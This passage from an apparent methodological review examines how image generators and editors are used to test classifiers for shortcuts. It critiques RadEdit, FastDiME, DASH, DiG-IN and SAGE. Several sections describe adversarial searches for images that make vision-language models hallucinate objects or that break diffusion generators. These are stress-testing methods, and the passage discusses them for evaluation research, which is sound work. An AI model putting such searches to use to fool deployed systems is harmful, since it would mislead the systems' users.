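The edited set for pneumothorax has 628 images (629 by another count in the same paper), but the real test set has only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. Those 16 are enough for a rough check of whether the result transfers to real X-rays, since a classifier should get about three right at 17.9% accuracy and about 15 at 93%. Pérez-García and colleagues modelled the test on earlier work by Rueckel and colleagues, who had found that pneumothorax classifiers did significantly worse on real X-rays with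 a drain and no pneumothorax.

A simple calculation shows what an editor that removes drains could have hidden. Suppose it removes the drain from a share $q$ of the images, and that the first classifier is right 95% of the time when both drain and disease are gone. Its measured accuracy would be

$$0.18\,(1 - q) + 0.95\,q.$$

At $q = 0.8$ this is 80%, about the same as the second classifier's 81.7%.

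In the COVID-19 test, uncontrolled edits could hide the flaw in another way. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing an X-ray from an unfamiliar collection makes it look more like the diffusion model's training images. Those images included the collection that supplied all the negatives. A classifier that recognises collections might then label the edited X-ray negative because its overall style had changed.

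### When the lung border moves

The researchers also tested networks that outline the lungs. They added disease or a device to X-rays of healthy lungs and compared each network's outline with the original hand-drawn one. This comparison is fair only if the edit doesn't move the lung border.

One test of the editing methods used them to add fluid to the lungs in X-rays, then ran a network trained on a large, varied set of X-rays. The network's Dice score was 95.5 on the original images, 93.9 after editing with RadEdit and 80.1 after editing with LANCE. Someone using LANCE might have blamed the network for the 15-point drop, though most of it probably came from the edit. Masks alone were not enough to prevent such a drop. The network scored only 86.2 when RadEdit used an older way of recovering the noise from the original image.

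The main test compared this network with a second one trained mostly on healthy patients. Adding a pacemaker lowered the second network's score by 12.4 points and the first's by 8.2. The difference of 4.2 points is better evidence of a weakness due to training than the full 12.4, because flaws in the edits should affect both networks. Adding consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, gave a difference of 4.1 points.

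### A word learned from the dataset's own photographs

Editing an existing image keeps most of its content, while generating one from a prompt leaves more room for unwanted changes. Vendrow and colleagues call these changes confounding shifts. One example is the empty plates that made grass appear to severely hurt an ImageNet classifier's performance. Plain prompts also produced bridges with different columns from those in ImageNet and wolves of the wrong subspecies.

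They tried to fix this by using textual inversion to learn a new word for each class. The word is represented in the generator as a list of numbers. Textual inversion leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts only these numbers, until the generator is as good as possible at removing noise from ImageNet's photographs of the class.

A word learned this way also carries the dataset's correlations. That is useful for testing grass, because the plates keep their food and only the setting should change. It would be a problem for the drain test, because a word learned from X-rays of pneumothorax would probably add drains to the generated images. A prompt can sometimes override the learned association, as it did when Vendrow and colleagues asked for empty plates.

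A CLIP filter discarded pictures that didn't seem to show the object or the requested change. It kept 92.6% of the plain pictures but only 29.9% of those that added a person. The filter may also remove good pictures that are hard for CLIP to recognise. If those pictures are also hard for the classifier, removing them will make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

Workers found the requested object and the requested change more often in the generated pictures than in results from Bing. Images retrieved from LAION-5B showed the change about as often, but more of them lacked the object. This comparison measures whether the images match the request, not whether classifiers respond to them as they would to photographs. Vendrow and colleagues tested the latter only with photographs they took of a real plate. They report the label for each photograph rather than error rates, so this evidence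 supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Guiding an edit with a classifier's gradient

Both methods above start with a person who already suspects a feature. A classifier-guided counterfactual instead uses the classifier to find the change. DiME, an early diffusion method of this kind, adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the mean $\mu(x_t)$ and variance $\Sigma(x_t)$ of a slightly cleaner image, and DiME shifts the mean:

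$$\mu_g(x_t) = \mu(x_t) - \Sigma(x_t)\big(\lambda_c \nabla L_c + \lambda_1 \nabla L_1 + \lambda_p \nabla L_{\text{perc}}\big).$$

$L_c$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the desired label. The other two losses penalise differences from the original image in pixels and in the features that another network computes.

The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore runs a complete denoising process at every step just to get a clean image for the classifier. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replace this with a single estimate,

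$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the original signal is left. Their method, FastDiME, edited 1,000 faces in 46 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for DiME. It also makes its own mask by marking where the estimate already differs from the original, and it resets the rest of the image.

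The diffusion model's prediction and the classifier's gradient both shape every step, so the finished edit reflects both, as in the earlier attacks. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that earlier methods ignore spurious correlations in how images are generated, and that this often causes unintended changes.

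### FastDiME's test for shortcut learning

Weng and colleagues test for shortcuts by guiding the edit with a separate classifier that detects the suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker. They run the classifier under test on the original and edited images. If its confidence that the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly) drops once the pacemaker is gone, it may be relying on pacemakers.

They checked this on classifiers with known amounts of bias. For each of four tasks, they trained a ResNet-18 on each of three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. The 50% set was fully balanced. The test images were also balanced, and the edits removed the shortcut from images that had it and added it to those that didn't.

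Weng and colleagues report the average absolute change in confidence, and also the signed change for removing and for adding the shortcut. The signed changes allow a useful separation. Suppose the shortcut contributes $h$ to the classifier's confidence, and the editing itself lowers confidence by $c$ in either direction. The average falls in confidence are then

$$d_{\text{remove}} = h + c, \qquad d_{\text{add}} = -h + c,$$

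so $h = (d_{\text{remove}} - d_{\text{add}})/2$. The last three columns give this estimate.

| Diagnosis or label | Shortcut | Absolute change, 100% | 75% | 50% | $h$, 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
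| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both measures rise with the bias in the training set, so the test works under these conditions. But a large absolute change does not by itself show that a classifier learned a shortcut. The balanced cardiomegaly classifier's confidence changed by 0.12 on average, although $h$ is close to zero. For the balanced age classifier, both removing and adding a smile lowered confidence, by 0.09 and 0.04, which is more consistent with a side effect of editing than with reliance on smiles. The separation between shortcuts and editing side effects is approximate, because confidence is limited to between 0 and 1 and may have more room to change in one direction than the other.

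The chest drain example shows how a test can understate a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. The most biased classifier ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 98% of the time on similarly biased images, but only 65% of the time on balanced ones, so it had clearly learned something that goes with drains. But removing the drains lowered its confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. The edits may have left parts of the drains behind, or the classifier may also have used some other sign of treatment.

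The same ambiguity arises in *PRISM* (2025), where a classifier still reported support devices after an edit had removed them. The paper attributes the error to devices often accompanying pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, but traces of the devices left by the edit could have the same effect. Retraining with edited images fixed the error, but this doesn't settle the cause, because the classifier might have learned that edited images don't contain devices.

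### A generator that learned the same correlation

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may reproduce spurious correlations from its training data and change the disease along with the shortcut. To reduce this risk, they trained the pacemaker detector and the other medical shortcut detectors only on images of diseased patients, and used masks to limit the edits.

Separating $h$ from $c$ doesn't solve this problem. If removing a pacemaker also makes the heart look smaller, and adding one makes it look larger, a classifier that uses only the heart will produce a positive $h$. The balanced classifiers provide a better check, because they were tested on the same edited images and their training didn't reward relying on the shortcut. If the edits had changed the signs of disease much, $h$ should have moved away from zero for these classifiers, but it stayed within about 0.01 of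 zero on the three medical tasks. The balanced cardiomegaly classifier also separated diseased from healthy patients about as well after the edits as before.

This is good evidence that the pacemaker edits mostly left the disease alone, although that classifier was only moderately accurate and could have missed subtle changes to the heart. To repeat the check on an ordinary classifier, an auditor would need to train a balanced one, which requires labels for both the disease and the suspected shortcut.

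Papers on newer methods report better images, but their usual scores don't settle this question. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, repeated the pacemaker task at higher resolution. Their method changed the pacemaker classifier's label in 100% of cases, as did FastDiME and another recent method. That classifier also guided the edits, so the score doesn't establish that the pacemaker is gone or that the disease is still there. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, say that methods of this kind generally lack ground truth for validating the edits. One of the standard scores they use improves when an edit's side effects match correlations in the training data, and those are often the side effects to avoid when testing shortcuts.

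### Edits made with no classifier

Another control is to make the edit without a classifier to explain. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses a StyleGAN2 generator and two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. The method splits the code for each image into a part $c$ common to both sets and a part $s$ specific to its own set, so that $c + s$ reproduces the image. Replacing $s$ with the matching part from a scan in the other set adds or removes a tumour.

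During training, one auxiliary network is trained to predict from $c$ which set an image came from, and others are trained to predict $s$ from $c$. The method adjusts the split to make both tasks hard. On the brain scans, the separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier identified the set correctly 95% of the time from $s$ and 58% of the time from $c$, compared with 50% for guessing.

Edits made without the target classifier could serve as a baseline for edits guided by it. If the drain disappears from an X-ray edited without the classifier, the cause must be the data or the generator. Its disappearance in a guided edit is then weak evidence about the classifier. A change that appears only with guidance is more likely to reflect something the classifier uses.

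He and Gori instead present their method as a better source of explanations, because guided edits can inherit a classifier's biases. They compare it with DiME and FastDiME on image quality, speed and how often the edit produces the intended label. When removing tumours, their edits produced the intended label 91% of the time, compared with 70% for FastDiME. They also state that, without strong assumptions, neither their method nor the guided ones can identify the true underlying factors or discover causes.

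The method is limited as a baseline because it puts whatever distinguishes the two sets into $s$. If most patients with a pneumothorax also have a drain, $s$ will include the drain as well as the disease. A drain that disappears without guidance therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier uses drains, since it may have learned the same correlation from the same X-rays.

The baseline should also use the same generator as the guided edit. Comparing He and Gori's StyleGAN2 edits with FastDiME's would both change the generator and remove the classifier, so either change could explain a difference. A fairer comparison would keep FastDiME's diffusion model and masks but guide the edits with a network trained on balanced data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also edits images without a specific classifier, by changing a general-purpose vision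 network's internal representation along learned directions. Its edits may reflect correlations in that network as well as in the generator.

### What the generator draws inside a mask

A mask limits where an edit acts but not what the generator draws there. RadEdit assumes the correlated features mostly occupy different places. A drain can have its own mask, but a difference in contrast or tissue texture between two hospitals also affects the diseased area. Some changes also can't be confined to a fixed outline. Pérez-García and colleagues couldn't test lung segmentation on enlarged hearts, because a larger heart changes the correct outline of the lungs.

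Zeng and colleagues edited smiles in images of faces and used another network to count how many facial attributes changed. The average was 2.95 without a mask and 1.44 with one. Weakening the guidance as the edit neared its goal, and stopping once the classifier was confident enough, lowered the average further to 1.22. The researchers note that a mask alone can't prevent changes that are too strong within the selected region.

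A mask can also hide what the generator changed elsewhere. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) measured an edited X-ray before and after the final step, which pastes original pixels back outside a mask. In regions that were supposed to stay the same, the average error fell from 0.0190 to 0.0075 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so most of the apparent preservation came from pasting. The generator still produced the area inside the mask as part of an image with other changes, and may have drawn it to match them. Afaq and Raza also point out that pasting doesn't guarantee that the mask covers the right region.

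Unrequested changes inside the mask are a much stronger objection when an edit changes the classifier's output, because any of them could be the cause. In RadEdit's drain test, though, the classifier mostly still predicted a pneumothorax after the edit. Unrequested changes could explain that only if this classifier, but not the second one, classified them as a pneumothorax.

A control for such cases would redraw the same region with a prompt that describes the disease already there. If that changes the classifier's output about as much as removing the disease does, the redrawing itself probably caused the change.

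## Diffusion-guided search checked against web photographs and a second classifier

An edited X-ray contains generated pixels, so any test that uses one needs a control for the effects of image generation. *DASH* (2025), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, avoids this problem by using a diffusion model only to guide the search and taking its evidence from images on the web.

The researchers target vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. These models often report objects that are not in the image, an error called hallucination. The researchers ask the model whether it can see a named object, yes or no, so it works like a two-label classifier for that object. They ran the search on PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one using Vicuna as its language model and the other Mistral.

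### From a deceptive picture to a cluster of real images

For each object, a language model writes 50 captions of scenes that often go with the object but contain neither the object nor any part of it. DASH-LLM, the version that doesn't use an image generator, uses these captions directly as search queries.

DASH-OPT turns each of the same captions into a picture, using a fast version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one denoising step. Over 25 optimisation steps, it adjusts the starting noise and the encoded caption so that the vision-language model becomes more confident in "yes" while an object detector still finds no such object. The best picture from these steps becomes the query. For "leopard", one search started from a caption about cracks in a rock and added beads that the caption didn't mention. For "bathtub", a shelf of scented lotions turned into a person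 shopping for bath bombs.

After that, both routes follow the same steps:

1. The program retrieves the images closest to the query from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned version of the LAION-5B web collection, and drops near-duplicates.
2. It keeps an image if the vision-language model answers "yes" and the detector's confidence that the object is present is no more than 0.1.
3. It uses each image it kept as a new query, to find more like it.
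4. It groups the successful images into clusters by visual similarity.

SNAFUE also retrieved images by embedding, but it used the target model's own embedding and a fixed pool of about 250,000 images. DASH uses the embedding from a separate CLIP model, so a hidden texture in the synthetic picture can't affect the retrieval unless that CLIP model also responds to it. This protection is weaker for LLaVA-NeXT, which processes images with a CLIP model too.

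If Stable Diffusion XL's texture causes the target to output "yes", the target should output "no" for real images without that texture, and the query should yield no cluster. A generator artifact can therefore waste a search but can't by itself create a false cluster. The method uses the generator to propose hypotheses and real images to test them.

A cluster directly supports the claim that the model errs on real photographs of this kind. It doesn't establish that the bath bombs themselves cause the error, because the photographs may also show bright colours, shop shelves and packaging. The cluster's size also doesn't show how often bath bomb photographs produce the error, since the program keeps only the images that do. Measuring that would require a new sample of bath bomb photographs, chosen without regard to the model's answers.

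### What the generator adds to a list of captions

Across 380 objects and the three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images, an average of about 17 clusters per object for each model and 50 images per cluster. DASH-OPT's images were more diverse than DASH-LLM's. Both methods found far more hallucinations for rare objects than for objects common in photographs, but DASH-OPT's advantage in numbers was largest for the common ones.

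*DASH* gives examples of overlap between the two routes but no overall figure. For Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, the caption-only search found that LLaVA-NeXT Mistral also reported the cake in images of German crafts, festivals and traditional buildings. DASH-OPT found some of the same things, such as Christmas decorations, but also a cluster of 111 images with fountain pens and another of 66 with wooden kitchen utensils. Both routes found mountains for the ptarmigan, a bird of cold regions. Several peaks and ridges in the United States are called Ptarmigan, so the model may have learned the association from captions of landscape photographs.

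DASH-LLM searches with text, so the image generator can't have suggested the clusters it finds. This makes it a useful comparison with DASH-OPT, but the two differ in more than the generator. DASH-OPT also uses feedback from the target model, and it searches with a picture instead of a sentence. Any of these differences might explain why the fountain pens turned up. Searching with the pictures Stable Diffusion XL produced before the optimisation would help separate these explanations. If those pictures also led to the pens, the target's feedback wasn't needed to find them.

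The routes aren't fully independent either, because DASH-OPT starts from DASH-LLM's captions. Twenty-five steps can take a picture some way from its caption, as happened with the bath bombs, but poor captions could limit both searches.

### Checking that the object is absent

A "yes" is a hallucination only if the object is missing from the image. To measure how often the detector missed an object that was present, the researchers looked at ten random images per object from DASH-OPT's results for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

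Unlike the error rate for Imagen, which covered all of its pictures, the 5.2% applies directly to the apparent failures.

Photographs with human labels can have the same problem. On POPE, an older hallucination benchmark, PaliGemma answered "yes" for 137 of 4,500 cases where the labels said the object was absent. When the researchers looked again, 35 of the 137 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous. Those 35 labeling errors are only 0.8% of the 4,500 cases but a quarter of the supposed hallucinations.

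The detector's errors mostly involved a few objects. It didn't count trucks or vans as cars, and it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. A whole cluster for "car" could therefore be false even though most clusters for other objects are sound. Looking at a few images from each cluster would catch most such cases.

### The same images shown to other models

The researchers also built a benchmark, DASH-B, with 1,341 of the deceptive images and an equal number that do contain the named object. It covers 70 objects. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for some of the 18 models on its leaderboard:

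| Model | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 95.7% | 23.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 97.8% | 42.7% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 97.8% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 91.6% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 93.4% | 69.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 97.7% | 73.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 96.9% | 89.6% |

The researchers had searched the bottom three models, so those models' high error rates partly reflect how the images were chosen. The other models had no part in the original searches but still made many of the same errors. These images didn't come from the generator, so the shared errors must have a cause other than its artifacts, such as similar training data.

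The right-hand column overstates how much these images' content matters. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna answers "yes" almost as often without the object as with it, which could reflect a general tendency to answer "yes". Ordinary images without the object would give a baseline for each model. PaliGemma-3B's rate on POPE was only 3%, so most of its 73.6% is probably specific to the deceptive images, although the two benchmarks use different objects.

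Training PaliGemma further on the images found for it reduced its hallucinations. This can't have worked by teaching the model to ignore something peculiar to an image generator, as training on BigGAN's patches could have.

### Failures that DASH can't return

DASH can find a failure only if one of the routes proposes it and ReLAION-5B contains images of it. Smaller collections can miss failures. PaliGemma falsely detected apples in images of colourful Wellington boots and sausages in images of baobab trees, but it didn't make these errors on the most similar images in COCO or in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images. Even billions of web images may include few from a factory floor or a hospital's archive. If the generator was trained on similar web images, it is also unlikely to produce what the collection lacks.

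When a synthetic image fools the model and no real image does, the generator may have introduced an artifact, or the collection of real images may lack photographs of such a scene. DASH discards the case either way. Photographing the scene would show which explanation is right, as photographing a real plate did for the supposed failure on grass.

The detector also removes some real failures. If an image makes both the vision-language model and the detector report an object that isn't there, step 2 rejects it. The program's results are therefore biased toward errors that the detector doesn't make.

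The web images also include harbours built in Minecraft, scenes from video games and abstract art. The search tool didn't make these, so they are still evidence against a generator artifact, but they don't show how a model handles photographs. Anyone evaluating a camera system would have to count the photographs separately.

### Two classifiers looking at one picture

Two years earlier, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, had used a diffusion model to find pictures on which two classifiers disagree. They start with Stable Diffusion's picture for "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. They then adjust the starting noise and the encoded prompt to maximise

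$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x),$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the two classifiers' confidences that picture $x$ shows class $y$. The gradient passes back through the whole denoising process. To discourage adversarial noise, they average it over 16 random crops of the picture with a little noise added to each.

Both classifiers receive the same image, including any flaws in it. If a flaw adds $a_f$ to one classifier's confidence and $a_g$ to the other's, it contributes $a_f - a_g$ to their disagreement, which is zero when the two effects are equal.

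But the search maximizes the disagreement, so it will favour any flaw that affects $f$ much more than $g$. A flaw also cancels out of the disagreement only if it changes both classifiers' confidence equally, not just their log-odds. Suppose a flaw adds 3 to the log-odds of both classifiers, which start at −1 for $f$ and −6 for $g$. The confidence of $f$ rises from 0.27 to 0.88, while that of $g$ rises only from 0.002 to 0.05. The disagreement grows from 0.27 to 0.83, even though both classifiers are equally sensitive to the flaw in log-odds.

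Metzen and colleagues tested two networks on orange minivans, and most of the difference between them on generated pictures disappeared on web photographs. This is a reason not to read too much into disagreement on generated pictures.

Subtraction also removes any shortcut that both classifiers learned. Cats seem to make both the ResNet18 and the VGG-16 more confident in "carton", so a search for pictures they disagree on would probably miss this effect. A second classifier trained on different data works better for finding shortcuts that come from ImageNet.

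### Smooth animals, empty glasses and wooden spoons

One comparison paired a network trained to resist adversarial noise with an ordinary network of the same design. Pictures that favoured the robust network kept the object's shape but looked smooth and cartoon-like, while those that favoured the ordinary network had richer texture and altered shapes. A generator that tends to smooth surfaces could produce the cartoon-like look, but earlier studies had found that robust networks rely more on shape, which independently supports the view that the difference comes from the networks.

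Another comparison used two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer. The search for "goblet" found empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B labelled "goblet" and the transformer labelled "red wine". For "tabby cat", only the transformer gave the label high confidence on a close-up with large green eyes, and only ConvNeXt-B did so on a more distant cat whose eyes weren't visible. Augustin and colleagues report no test of these differences on photographs, so the differences are best treated as hypotheses.

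They did look for photographs in a third comparison, between ConvNeXt-B and a CLIP model. This CLIP model had no training for ImageNet's labels in particular. It compares an image with the text of each class name and picks the closest match. The search found four errors that seem to come from the words in those names. For each, the researchers wrote a short description and used it to retrieve images from LAION-5B:

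| What the picture shows | CLIP's label | Result with web images |
|---|---|---|
| A stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge | Many images confirmed the error |
| A spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon | Many images confirmed the error |
| A waffle | Waffle iron | ConvNeXt-B was also confident for some waffles |
| A bar, or the word "bar", in outer space | Space bar | Few images fitted the description |

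In the generated picture of waffles, only CLIP seemed to confuse the food with a waffle iron. On the web photographs, ConvNeXt-B sometimes made the same mistake, probably because ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles.

The bridges and spoons are better evidence, but CLIP was involved at every stage. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP model, and the retrieval tool uses one to rank web images. If CLIP models generally place "a spoon on a wooden table" close to "wooden spoon", the tool will tend to return photographs that another CLIP model mislabels. The errors on those photographs would still be real, but they might be less common among photographs chosen another way.

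ImageNet's validation set avoids this bias because nobody chose its photographs to match the suspected error. A stone arch bridge belongs to the class "viaduct", and CLIP labelled seven of the 50 viaduct photographs (14%) "steel arch bridge". With so few photographs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, but this is still the best evidence for any of the four errors. When the researchers edited misclassified viaducts until CLIP gave the right label, the shape of the arch changed, so shape may matter as well as the words.

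They also replaced ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer and found nearly the same four errors, so a peculiarity of ConvNeXt-B can't explain the results. This doesn't rule out an artifact that affects only CLIP, because such an artifact would remain whichever classifier replaced ConvNeXt-B. Testing for that requires a different generator or photographs.

A similar comparison can be made between neurons in a single network. Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make pictures for four neurons that all respond to some form of water. Each neuron responded strongly only to its own picture. A flaw common to all Stable Diffusion images can't explain these results, because a neuron that responded to it would have responded to all four pictures. As with two classifiers, the comparison is less useful for ruling out a flaw that appears in only one of the pictures.

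Gaps in the generator's coverage limit this method too, as Augustin and colleagues note. In one of their edits, the generator drew a person, evidently because it hadn't learned that "Clumber" is a breed of dog.

### When the generator is the target

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) reverses the roles by using classifiers to attack the generator. Its method, SAGE, looks for prompts or latent codes that make the generator fail, for example by producing no recognisable cat for "a photo of a cat". Because the generator's output is what is being tested, a person can settle each case by looking at the picture, and no check on photographs is needed.

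A person can't check every step of the search, so it uses classifiers to detect the cat. The search may then find a good picture of a cat that the classifiers fail to recognise, which is an ordinary attack on a classifier. Liu and colleagues found that a simple objective usually led to this result.

Their remedy is to use several models with different weaknesses. If model $i$ gives the object a probability $P_i(I)$ in picture $I$, the search maximises

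$$\sum_i \big(1 - 2P_i(I)\big).$$

The models include a vision transformer, an object detector and a classifier hardened against image corruptions. Even together, these were sensitive to adversarial noise and large changes of style. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. This classifier can't use colour or most texture, so it may still correctly classify a picture of a cat whose texture causes the other models to get it wrong.

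They ran the search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 40 times with the edge classifier and 40 times without it. With the classifier, the number of results that people confirmed as generator failures rose from 13 (32.5%) to 31 (77.5%), an increase far too large to attribute to chance. The edge classifier reduces false failures but can't eliminate them, because the scores are summed and several models that miss the cat can still outweigh one that detects it.

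For the final results, three people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as correct. In 76% of cases, the three ratings were identical or one differed by a single point. The search over latent codes always produced pictures that the classifiers labeled as failures, and people agreed in 80.7% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 74.6% for DeepFloyd and 88.9% for GLIDE. For a standard adversarial attack on Stable Diffusion's codes, the failure rate was 64.3% according to the classifiers but only 12.5% according to people.

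Classifiers can also miss generator failures. For "a cat drawing a flower", classifiers reported failures in 38% of Stable Diffusion's pictures, while people reported them in 97%. The pictures tended to be drawings of a cat and a flower, which a classifier that only looks for a cat would accept.

These failures matter for anyone who uses a generator to test classifiers. With the prompt "a photo of a cat and fish", Stable Diffusion 2.1 typically produced both animals, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. Wiles and colleagues' comparison of fly and crayfish images generated with and without an added description relies on the new words leaving the object in the picture. A few words can remove it even when people find the prompt clear. Random codes can also cause failures without any added words. For five object categories that SAGE had identified as fragile, GLIDE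 produced something unrelated to the prompt 50.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Some images reveal faults in both the generator and the classifiers. When Liu and colleagues directed the search toward a particular wrong object, it could produce distorted images that people couldn't identify but that both a standard and a hardened classifier labelled with high confidence. One was a white texture with black spots, typical of Dalmatians. The generator had failed to draw what the prompt asked for, and the classifiers had accepted the spots even though there was no dog in the image.
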